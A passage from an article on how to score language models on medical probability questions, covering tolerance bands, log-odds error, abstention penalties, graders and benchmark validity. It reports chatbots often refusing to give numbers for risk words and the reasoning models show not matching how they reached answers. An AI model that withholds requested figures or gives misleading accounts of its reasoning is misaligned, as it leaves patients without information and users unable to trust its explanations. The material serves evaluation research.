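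4. Accept "not computable" as an answer where it is true. *MedCalc-Pro* filters out cases that lack the necessary information, at least for its tasks with several calculators. That keeps the key clean, but a set without such cases can't show whether a model notices a gap. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping them and correcting the answer. The gap should be deliberate, however. Warner and colleagues found an exam question about why a relative risk was 0.52 in one group of patients and 0.96 in another, which refers to a summary that is missing from the benchmark.
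5. Publish a version number, a list of changes and the old editions, and attach the version to every score.

The prostate biopsy data from Monaghan and colleagues can show what the record for one item might contain.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Of 499 men with significant prostate cancer, 10 had a PSA density below 0.08. Of 1,663 men without it, 263 did. What is the likelihood ratio of a result below 0.08? |
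| Reference answer | 0.127, from (10 / 499) / (263 / 1,663) |
| Uncertainty in the source | 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Patients | Men who had a prostate biopsy, with the biopsy taken as correct |
| Help allowed | None, then the same item with code |
| Unanswerable version | Leaves out the men without cancer, so the reply should be that their results are missing |
| Version | 1.0, with the date and the names of the two people who calculated the answer |

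The confidence interval would matter only for a vignette item built on the same data. A result below 0.08 lowers a man's chance of significant cancer from 23% to 3.7%, but the ends of the interval give 2.0% and 6.6%. An answer key that accepted only 3.7% would be more precise than data with ten missed cancers can support.

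## Scoring the replies

Wang and colleagues explain that MedCalc-Bench accepts only numbers within 5% of the reference answer, so a reply of "2%" is wrong if the reference answer is 1.77%. This tolerance makes sense for most of the quantities in MedCalc-Bench, such as kidney function. It works badly for probabilities, because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, and a small difference near either end can matter more than a large one in the middle.

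### Six rules, four replies

A designer could score a numerical reply in at least six ways:

- **Exact match:** the reply equals the reference answer, here to one decimal place.
- **5% band:** the reply lies within 5% of the reference answer, so an answer of 1.77% allows anything from 1.68% to 1.86%.
- **Answer range:** the reply falls in the same range as the reference answer. The cuts here are 5% and 54%, from one of EBMQA's sensitivity questions.
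- **Absolute error:** the gap in percentage points.
- **Percentage error:** the gap divided by the reference answer.
- **Error in log-odds:** the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of the reply and the odds of the reference answer. The table shows the ratio itself (the larger odds divided by the smaller), which is easier to read.

The table applies all six to replies about the invented test, with its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%.

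| Question and reference answer | Reply | Exact | 5% band | Range | Absolute error | Percentage error | Odds wrong by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPV at 0.1% prevalence: 1.77% | 2% | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.2 points | 13% | 1.13 |
| PPV at 10% prevalence: 66.7% | 64% | Wrong | Right | Right | 2.7 points | 4% | 1.13 |
| PPV at 1% prevalence: 15.4% | 90%, the sensitivity | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 74.6 points | 485% | 49.5 |
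| NPV at 1% prevalence: 99.9% | 95%, the specificity | Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 points | 4.9% | 49.5 |

The 5% band is too strict for some answers and too loose for others. It excludes "2%", which no doctor would treat differently from 1.77%. It includes 95% as the NPV, because 5% of 99.9 is nearly five percentage points, so the band runs from 94.9% to beyond 100%. An NPV of 95% means that 1 in 20 people with a negative result has the disease, when the true figure is about 1 in 940. If the question had asked for the chance of disease after a negative result, the band would have run from 0.101% to 0.112%, and the equivalent answer, 5%, would have failed.

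In the last two rows, the model made the same mistake of repeating a property of the test when the question asked about people with a given result. The two errors are equally large only when measured in odds. In both cases the odds are off by a factor of 49.5, which is the 495 false positives divided by the 10 false negatives in a group of 10,000.

The band causes a similar problem for relative risks. In the trial where events fell from 4% to 3%, the relative risk is 0.75 and the odds ratio is 0.742, so a model that calculates the odds ratio by mistake passes easily.

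Exact-match scoring depends on the rounding. If answers are rounded to the nearest whole percent, "2%" is correct, but so is "100%" for the NPV, which would mean that the test never misses anyone. Wang and colleagues allow a larger error when the reply has fewer decimal places, so 10.65 may be off by 0.005 and 10.6 by 0.05. If this rule were extended to whole numbers, "2%" would pass and "1.76%" would fail, although 1.76% is closer to the correct value. A prompt that asks for a fixed number of decimal places avoids this problem.

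### Errors near zero

Percentage error becomes very large when the reference answer is close to zero. Rodman and colleagues reported it alongside the absolute error for each of their diagnostic cases. For the man with foul-smelling urine, GPT-4's estimates before the test missed by 26.2 percentage points on average, a percentage error of 5,240%. The percentage is this large because the error was divided by 0.5%, the midpoint of a reference range from 0% to 1%. Dividing by 1%, the top of the range, would have roughly halved it. For a question whose correct answer was 0%, the practitioners' percentage error was infinite.

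Percentage error can also make a small miss look worse than a large one. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.2 percentage points after a negative mammogram, an error of 751%, and by 38.5 points after a positive chest X-ray, an error of 69%. An average of percentage errors over several diseases therefore depends almost entirely on the rarest one.

Suppose a woman's chance of breast cancer is 0.2% and a model puts it at 1%, which is close to what GPT-4 did before the mammogram. The absolute error is 0.8 points, the same as for a reply of 50.8% when the answer is 50%. The percentage error is 400%, but would be only 80% if the two numbers were swapped. The model's odds are 1 to 99 and the true odds are 1 to 499, a roughly fivefold difference that stays the same if they are swapped. The model's error is the same as if it had correctly updated on a test result with a likelihood ratio of 5 that the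 woman never had.

Errors in log-odds also add, because Bayes' rule multiplies the pre-test odds by the likelihood ratio. If a model's pre-test odds are five times too high and its likelihood ratio is half what it should be, its post-test odds are 2.5 times too high. A designer who asks for both the pre-test and post-test probabilities can see how much of the final error comes from each step.

On a log-odds scale, a reply of 0% or 100% has an infinite error unless the reference answer is the same. The designer needs a floor, such as counting 0% as 0.01%, and should publish it. Log-odds can also exaggerate differences that nobody would act on. A reply of 0.01% when the answer is 0.001% is wrong by a factor of ten, but both figures mean that the patient almost certainly doesn't have the disease. Near a treatment threshold, log-odds can understate differences that matter. With a threshold of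 75%, a reply of 80% instead of 66.7% is wrong only by a factor of two but would lead the doctor to treat.

Correlation cannot replace any of these measures. McKinney and colleagues point out that it shows only whether replies and reference answers rise and fall together. A model that always gave half the correct PPV would still have a perfect correlation.

| What the item asks for | Suitable rule |
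| --- | --- |
| A whole number, such as a number needed to treat | Exact match, with the rounding rule in the prompt |
| A published figure from memory | A range based on the source's confidence interval, or ranges that split where a decision would change |
| A PPV, NPV or post-test probability, with all the numbers supplied | Odds within a factor of 1.15 of the reference answer |
| An estimate for a described patient | The factor by which the odds miss the nearest end of the reference range, and zero error inside it |
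| A relative risk | The ratio of the reply to the reference answer, with event rates that keep the odds ratio well away from it |
| A decision to treat or not | Whether the reply and the reference answer fall on the same side of the threshold |

The factor of 1.15 is a judgment. It accepts 2% for 1.77% and 99.9% for 99.89%, and it rejects both replies that copied a figure from the question. It also accepts the 64%, which matters little if the model answered without working through the calculation. If the model did work through it, a separate mark for arithmetic can catch the error.

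### Who won EBMQA?

The counts that Avnat and colleagues published for their 22,000 numerical questions support either model, depending on the rule.

| Scoring rule | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, of the questions answered | **61.3%** | 56.7% |
| Correct, of all questions ("I do not know" counts as wrong) | 39.0% | **54.7%** |
| Average of the accuracies on low, middle and high answers | 55.0% | **58.7%** |
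| Points per 100 questions, losing half a point per wrong answer | 26.7 | **33.9** |
| Points per 100 questions, losing one point per wrong answer | **14.4** | 13.0 |
| Points per 100 questions, losing three points per wrong answer | **−34.9** | −70.4 |

Claude 3 Opus declined 7,995 questions and GPT-4 declined 785. GPT-4 therefore gave 3,455 more right answers and 3,755 more wrong ones, or 7,210 more answers in all. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, GPT-4 scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.92 of a point.

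On the 100-question sample, choosing at random scored 33% and always choosing the most common answer scored 47%. If "I do not know" counts as wrong, Claude 3 Opus's 39.0% is probably lower than the score from always picking the middle range.

The third row removes that program's advantage by giving equal weight to the three groups of questions, those whose correct answer is low, middle or high. McKinney and colleagues call this macro-averaging. A program that always picked the middle would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other two, and average 33%. Claude 3 Opus loses its lead under this rule because much of that lead came from favouring the middle option. The average still leaves out the questions that each model declined.

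For a doctor who will look up whatever the model declines to answer, the relevant figures are accuracy on answered questions and the share answered. The second row is fairer for someone who has no other source. The third row is best for comparing what the two models know, because neither guessing middle values nor the mix of answers can raise it much.

### Giving credit for "I do not know"

Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that this is a main reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

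Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and set the penalty to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and at 90% it is 9. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A designer who copied the 2 would be rewarding any answer with more than a 67% chance of being right.

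The last two rows of the EBMQA table use thresholds of 50% and 75%. At 75%, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, but this is not a fair criticism of either because the test did not penalize wrong answers this way.

Stating the penalty may not change much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% did not make them more cautious, and abstentions fell by 5.5 percentage points. The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than a percentage point.

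Part of the problem may be that the models lacked an accurate estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon also gave them that probability and asked whether to answer. They still barely responded to the threshold. These models were small, and larger ones seem to do somewhat better. In a 2026 case study that Moon cites, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than a model that always abstained.

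A high abstention rate on a medical test is weak evidence that a model declines the questions it would get wrong. A designer should ask the same recall questions at two confidence thresholds and report how often the model declined, whether it declined more at the higher threshold, and how accurate its answers were. A model that declines a question at 50% but answers it at 90% isn't following the thresholds.

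Items with missing information need different scoring, because the correct answer is to decline. A reply that names the missing number, such as the prevalence, should get full credit, and a bare "I do not know" should get less. Otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on these items. Declining is wrong on a calculation item that supplies every number.

### What the answer format changes

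Multiple-choice options help a model even when it can't work out the answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the replacement was correct in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68.

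| Model | Original version | "None of the other answers" | Fall, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The article's text attributes three of these drops to the wrong models, but the table's counts are consistent. The published confidence intervals also seem wrong. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, so they probably come from an earlier set of 74 questions. The intervals are wide in any case, running from 3 to 19 points for DeepSeek-R1.

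Bedi and colleagues show that multiple-choice scores overstate how often these models would reach the right answer without seeing it. They also conclude that the models match patterns, since a model that truly reasoned should do equally well on both versions. That conclusion is too strong, because the version with "none" is harder for a careful reasoner too. Exam questions usually ask for the best option, and a model can find the best of five without being sure of it. To choose "none", it has to decide that the best remaining option isn't good enough. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and scores fell least for the two built to reason at length, so newer models' scores may well fall less.

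Replacing the correct option with "none of these" suits calculations better than diagnoses, because no clinician is needed to confirm that a number is wrong. For example, a prevalence of 6%, a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 12% give a positive predictive value of 27.1%. The options could be 70%, 82%, 88% and "none of these". A model that neglects the base rate will find its answer among them. However, a model that makes a division error and gets 32% would also choose "none of these" and score a point. It is therefore better to ask for the number directly, which also reveals mistakes that the designer didn't foresee.

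### Repeats, intervals and families of items

The same model can give different replies to the same question, and the order of the options can affect its reply. When Avnat and colleagues put 100 questions to Claude 3 Opus with the options in four different orders, its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4. The 5 points that Claude 3 Opus lost without the "I do not know" option could therefore be due to chance. McKinney and colleagues recommend running each case several times with a fixed version of the model and fixed settings.

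A designer who repeats each question also has to choose how to combine the replies. Suppose a model is asked for a PPV ten times and gives the correct value, 66.7%, six times and the sensitivity, 90%, four times. Scoring only the median reply gives full marks, while scoring each run gives 60%. The per-run score is more useful because a doctor normally asks once.

Repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. Rodman and colleagues had 100 replies to each case but only five cases. The replies show precisely how GPT-4 responds to the woman with chest pain, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a patient outside the five cases.

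For separate questions, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. A model that gets 60% of 400 items right has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 percentage points either way. Items that share a template are not separate, though. In a prevalence sweep, a model that can't use Bayes' rule will tend to fail several of the four items together. The usual correction divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1) × r

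where m is the number of items in a family and r is the correlation between the results within it. With families of four and a correlation of 0.8, the 400 items are worth only about 118, and the interval widens to 9 points either way. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data, gives the same protection if the program draws whole families instead of single items.

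Two models that answer the same items should be compared with a paired test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that on 100 items, model A is right on 8 that model B misses, and B is right on 2 that A misses, so A leads by 6 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

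### Marking the working

A reply can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, or the wrong one through a single mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore marked the formula, the values taken from the patient note, the arithmetic and the final answer in each reply to MedCalc-Bench, and passed a reply only if all four were correct. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this scheme, though a tighter rounding rule may explain some of the fall.

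Marking in order also shows where failures start, which a single accuracy figure would not. Accuracy fell both when the program that looked up formulas was removed and when the ability to run code was removed instead. Without the lookup program, the formula was the first error in 72% of failed replies. Without the ability to run code, arithmetic was the first error in 32% of failures, up from 3%.

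For a PPV item, the equivalent steps are the set-up (identifying the prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate), the method (dividing true positives by all positive results) and the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues count every step after a mistake as wrong. This suits a strict pass mark, but it hides whether the model did the later steps correctly. If a model misreads 6% as 16% and does everything else correctly, the designer should still give it the marks for method and arithmetic, as a teacher would.

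A model's written working may not show how it reached its answer. McKinney and colleagues cite an experiment in which cutting short or corrupting a model's reasoning often left its final answer unchanged. Marks for working therefore describe the explanation that the user sees. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) include this limit in their definition of expressed reasoning in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. Their rubric has separate five-point scales for, among other things, whether the facts are accurate, whether each step follows and whether anything critical is missing. They have not yet tested whether two raters would give the same marks. Yes-or-no marks should be more reliable for a PPV item because it has few steps.

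### Machine graders

A short program can score a number, but it isn't enough on its own when the reply is a paragraph. "About 2%", "0.0177" and "1 in 57" are all acceptable forms of the same answer. Judging the steps of the calculation is harder still, and most large studies now use a second language model for it.

These graders agree closely with experts on final answers. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with two medical experts on 46 questions. The grader agreed with the experts on 98% of final answers (the experts agreed with each other on 96%), 90% of formulas (85%), 88% of calculations (89%) and 78% of the values taken from the note (85%). Most of these gaps amount to only one to three replies, so the grader was roughly as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, except perhaps on the values.

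It did worse at naming the type of error. Its agreement with the experts was 74% on arithmetic errors and 73% on formula errors, compared with 96% and 89% for people without medical expertise. A designer who wants to know why replies fail should have people read a sample.

Graders need a reference answer to compare with. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, had experts write step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult medical questions and then mark the reasoning of 12 models. When the grader, GPT-4o mini, was given the experts' reasoning, its scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with their marks, where 1 is perfect. Without it, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.27. The unaided grader scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91 out of 1, while the experts' marks ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, so its scores were too high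 and barely reflected the differences between models.

The scores also depended on the grader. For the same set of replies, the larger graders gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small ones gave 0.70 to 0.89. Rewording the grader's instructions changed the score only from 0.54 to 0.57. GPT-4o mini took 52 minutes to do work that took the experts almost 62 hours.

Simple programs have trouble recognizing abstentions. In Moon's test, which was not medical, a language model's verdicts matched human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for a program that looked for matching answers and for phrases such as "I abstain". The program looked in the first sentence of each reply, but more than a third of the abstentions were not stated there.

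High agreement with the experts can also be misleading. If 95% of the replies are correct, a grader that passes every reply agrees with the experts 95% of the time. McKinney and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They also advise using a grader from a different model family, because models can favour replies from their own. The human-checked sample should include plenty of wrong replies.

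### A scoring sheet for one PPV item

The item reads: "In a group of people, 6% have disease X. A test is positive in 70% of those who have the disease and in 12% of those who do not. Someone from the group tests positive. What is the probability that this person has the disease? Give a percentage to one decimal place." The reference answer is 27.1%.

The last two columns score two invented replies. One includes the working (4.2% + 11.28% = 15.48%, then 4.2 / 15.48) but ends with 32%. The other is just "70%".

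| Line | What to record | Reply of 32% with working | Reply of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of reply | A number, a range, an abstention or none of these | Number | Number |
| Answer | Right if between 24.5% and 29.9%, which keeps the odds within a factor of 1.15 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Size of error | The factor by which the odds are wrong | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Set-up | Are 6%, 70% and 12% in their proper roles, with 94% healthy? | Yes | Not shown |
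| Method | Does it divide true positives by all positives? | Yes | Not shown |
| Arithmetic | Is each result correct, given the reply's own figures? | No | Not shown |
| Likely cause | The first wrong step, or a match with a known mistake | Slip in the division | Repeated the sensitivity |

Only the answer line counts towards the headline score. The other lines explain it. An entry of "not shown" is not a fault when the prompt forbids working. A program can fill in the first three lines, and a person or a tested machine grader can fill in the rest.

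Each model should get the item in ten fresh conversations, and the item's score is the share of right answers. The item also needs two companion items, each with its own sheet. One uses the same test at a prevalence of 50%, where the PPV is 85.4%, to catch a model that always answers low. The other leaves out the prevalence, and the right reply is that the probability can't be calculated without it. The three items count as one family when the designer calculates the confidence interval.

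The designer should fix the accepted range before seeing any replies and check that no known mistake falls inside it. If the range has to change later, the designer can follow the rule Jiang and colleagues give for their own rubric, which is to keep the original marks and score every affected reply again under the new version.

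## What a score says about use with patients

The item on that scoring sheet supplies the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, but a patient does not. To help with real patients, a model has to notice that a case calls for a calculation, find figures that fit the person, update them when a result arrives, and report the answer in words that someone will act on. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though seldom with numbers.

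### From the guideline to the laboratory report

Med Evidence Bench, the question set in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tests knowledge of a guideline separately from the ability to use one. Fourteen Chinese clinicians helped build its 1,536 items, which are divided into three levels. Ten models were tested on it in 2026.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
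| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardised scenario | 852 | A clinical question and every value needed to answer it | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Laboratory report | 365 | A real patient's full report, without a stated clinical problem | 0.182 to 0.447 |

The score is the share of available points the model earns. A reply with any of the listed dangerous errors gets no points for its item. On guideline knowledge, the best model answered at most seven more of the 319 questions correctly than the worst.

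On the laboratory reports, the models earned on average 0.77 of the points for picking out the relevant findings but only 0.39 for calculation. To earn the calculation points, a model had to notice that the report could be used to calculate a combined index or a corrected value, work it out and compare it with a threshold. Calculation items can't test whether a model would notice this, because their wording always makes clear that a calculation is needed. Forgotten formulas may explain some of the lost points, as in closed-book calculator tests.

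The lowest stage scores are harder to trust. Models scored 0.165 for matching the case to evidence, but those points required them to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, when the prompt had asked only for an interpretation. Longer replies also scored higher, by about 0.06 for every 1,000 characters. All the material was in Chinese. No physicians took the test, so we don't know whether doctors would score higher than 0.447. The three levels also differ in format and content, so although the drop in scores is large enough that some of it is probably real, it doesn't measure how much harder real cases are.

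### Do better scores go with better clinical work?

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, predicted clinical performance best, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The same analysis found a Kendall's tau of 0.52, which means that if one model beats another on MedQA, it also does better on the clinical task roughly three times in four.

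However, the correlation is mostly between one written test and another. Vignettes made up 39% of the clinical evaluations, quizzes 23% and board exams 16%, and two thirds of all the evaluations were multiple choice. The correlation was weaker for communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from records. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were also missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them.

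Tests with no medical content had correlations almost as high as MedQA's 0.59. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a coding test. Much of MedQA's correlation probably comes from general ability, which helps a model on any test.

A correlation across 85 models, which range from very weak to strong, also helps little in choosing between today's leading models, whose MedQA scores are nearly the same. The ranking of the leading models depends on the task. On Med Evidence Bench, the medical system OpenEvidence came seventh on the standardised scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. Warner and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first of 61 models on tasks with checkable answers and eighth of 12 on open-ended ones.

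### The start of a case

Doctors begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms, and pre-test probabilities start from that list. Leaving a disease off amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no test result can raise.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published cases presented in stages, from the first symptoms to treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

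The second figure exaggerates the weakness. The questions asked the model to select every answer that applied, and a reply counted as a failure unless it included all the right options and no wrong ones, so a model that named four of five diseases failed. In a regression on the proportion correct, the models scored only about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better as people normally use them.

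In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, the best model's first-choice diagnosis was right in 42% of 104 hard cases at presentation, and the best score rose to 56% after basic tests. The study had no doctors for comparison. Doctors also struggle when they know little about a patient, and any diagnostician should improve with more information.

In studies that do include doctors, the models score higher. In the emergency department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, o1 was right 67% of the time at triage, when staff first assess a patient, compared with 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, reports these figures and adds that the gap was no longer statistically significant by admission. It also points out that in five of the study's six experiments,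 the physicians had been scored earlier, by other graders, on different cases. In a Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, raters gave clinicians' answers an average of 2.86 for following guidelines and the models' answers 4.25 to 4.72. Those ratings are for written answers to written cases, where a model has an advantage over a busy clinician.

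### Which patients the model assumes

A benchmark's cases also come from a population, but rarely the one seen in a clinic. Journals choose quiz cases because they are unusual. Two studies from the University of Tokyo tested whether a model changes its diagnoses when told this.

In *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the written history and image captions from 150 neuroradiology quiz cases. One version of the prompt added that these were quizzes and that common diseases were less likely to come up. With that hint, Claude's first diagnosis was right in 48% of cases, up from 41%, and GPT-4o's top three diagnoses included the right one in 36%, up from 30%.

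Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, added a misleading version. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 cases from another radiology quiz and counted a case as correct if any of the model's three diagnoses was right.

| What the prompt said about the setting | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 64.9% |
| A quiz for radiologists, in which rare diseases are more likely | 70.2% |
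| A patient at a primary care clinic | 59.9% |

In the last row the score falls, but the reasoning is not clearly at fault. Rare diseases are even rarer in primary care, so a model that moves towards common ones is changing its pre-test probabilities in the right direction, and this counts as an error only under the quiz's answer key. In the first study, both models made the opposite error. For one case, they listed a loss of blood supply to the optic nerve after surgery among their diagnoses, then wrongly dropped it when told that the case was a quiz.

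Tuning a model or a prompt for quiz cases may therefore make it worse for ordinary patients. The changes were small, about five to seven percentage points, and each prompt ran only once per case. The prompts described the setting in words, so neither study shows whether the models shifted by the right amount. A designer could test this by setting the same vignette in a family practice and in a specialist hospital, asking for a probability each time, and comparing the change in odds with the change in prevalence.

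### How far new information should move a judgement

Medical schools have a test for the next step, updating a hypothesis. In a script concordance test, as *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes it, the student reads a case and a hypothesis, then receives new information and rates on a scale how it affects the hypothesis. The answer key comes from a panel of experts who answered the same question. Usually the panel's most common answer earns full credit, and the others earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose "more likely", three choose "no change" and one chooses "much more likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

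The answer to each of these items is a likelihood ratio expressed in words. "No change" means a ratio of 1, and "much more likely" means a large one.

McCoy and colleagues published a set of 750 such questions in 2025, with results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Of the ten models they tested, o3 scored highest with 67.8%, GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%, according to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. Some models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The models chose the extreme ends of the scale too often and seldom recognised when information should make no difference.

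That pattern fits GPT-4's overreaction to a positive stress test in the vignette items. EBMQA can't detect a model that treats every fact as evidence, because none of its answer ranges includes a likelihood ratio of 1.

A panel's opinion is a weaker answer key than a measured likelihood ratio. The practitioners whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed greatly overrated a positive stress test. If a panel did the same, a model that correctly answered "slightly more likely" would lose marks. Small panels make this worse. *ER-Reason* (2025), which adapts the method to emergency cases, relies on three physicians, so one unusual opinion makes up a third of the key. A designer can avoid the problem by using only findings with a published likelihood ratio and basing the key on that ratio. McCoy and colleagues also tested models that are now at least a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 may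 do better.

### Turning words into figures and back

A correct probability can still mislead if the words around it are wrong. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) posed as patients and asked four chatbots what ten expressions, such as "rare" and "likely", meant as a number. They sent each chatbot 800 prompts. ChatGPT-4o gave no figure in 94% of its replies, Gemini 2.0 in 93%, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. The chatbots refused to give a figure more often when the condition was serious, and more often still when the patient sounded anxious.

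Jackson and colleagues then instructed the chatbots to give a single number. The table compares the averages with how people interpret the words and with the European Commission's definitions for side effects.

| Word | European definition | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
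| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Likely | None | 72% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |

The right reply about a word like "common" depends on who used it. If a friend calls a side effect "common", 59% may be close to what the friend means. If a European drug leaflet does, the risk is at most 10%, and a patient who hears 65.5% from Gemini may stop taking a useful drug. A model asked about a leaflet should give the official range, so declining to give a number is a failure there, though it would be reasonable if a doctor had said "likely" offhand.

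Models also remove uncertainty when they reword clinical text. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients. When a model kept a diagnosis or finding from the original, it turned the statement into a definite one 38% to 45% of the time, so that "possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty cut this to between 24% and 40%, with higher rates in the versions for patients. The labels came from a program that reviewers found 82% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level of uncertainty correctly 78% of the time, so it could recognise hedges that it often failed to preserve. Test items that only require a model to read a probability would not reveal this problem.

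### From a wrong number to a wrong decision

No published study appears to have examined how a model's numerical errors affect the decisions of clinicians or patients. Du, Lu and Qu plan to test whether distorted uncertainty changes what clinicians do. The nearest work is a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, cited in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026). It concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong, among physicians using a language model for diagnosis, but it covers diagnostic reasoning in general.

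A model's overestimate of risk could plausibly lead clinicians to treat a patient, because the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey overestimated the risk of the woman with chest pain, and most of them would have treated her. An experiment could test this by giving clinicians her case, assigning them at random to see a model's estimate of 69%, a model's estimate of 8% (which fits the published evidence), or no estimate, and recording who would treat her. A fourth group could see 69% along with the sensitivity and specificity behind it, to test whether showing the inputs helps clinicians catch the error.

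Until someone runs such a study, a score supports only limited conclusions. A high score on calculation items rules out one explanation for a bad answer at the bedside, which is that the model can't combine the numbers when it has them. The model could still use a wrong pre-test probability, take a likelihood ratio from the wrong patients, or leave out a necessary calculation. It could also make rare errors. A model that answers all of 300 independent items correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 1%, or 100 wrong answers in 10,000, and that limit applies only to questions like those in the test.

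A low score is stronger evidence than a high one, provided that the answer key is sound. Real cases are messier than test items, so a model that reports a PPV of 90% instead of 15.4% when the question supplies every input is unlikely to do better with a patient's notes. But the result applies only to the model as tested. Giving the same model a calculator and a table of published test accuracy could remove the error, and a hospital that plans to use it that way should test that version.

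Scores for safety have the same limits. On Med Evidence Bench's laboratory reports, the models averaged 0.955 for avoiding dangerous errors, a score that covers only the errors the physicians had listed for each case. Machine graders can also be too lenient. When Afrasyab had four leading models judge replies to incomplete medical questions, all four passed 31 of the replies, but the stricter of two clinicians agreed on only 74% of those. Whether a model is safe to use also depends on which patients it is used for, who checks its figures and what they do with them. Testing this requires studies that observe clinicians and patients using the model, include a comparison group and record what happens to the patients.
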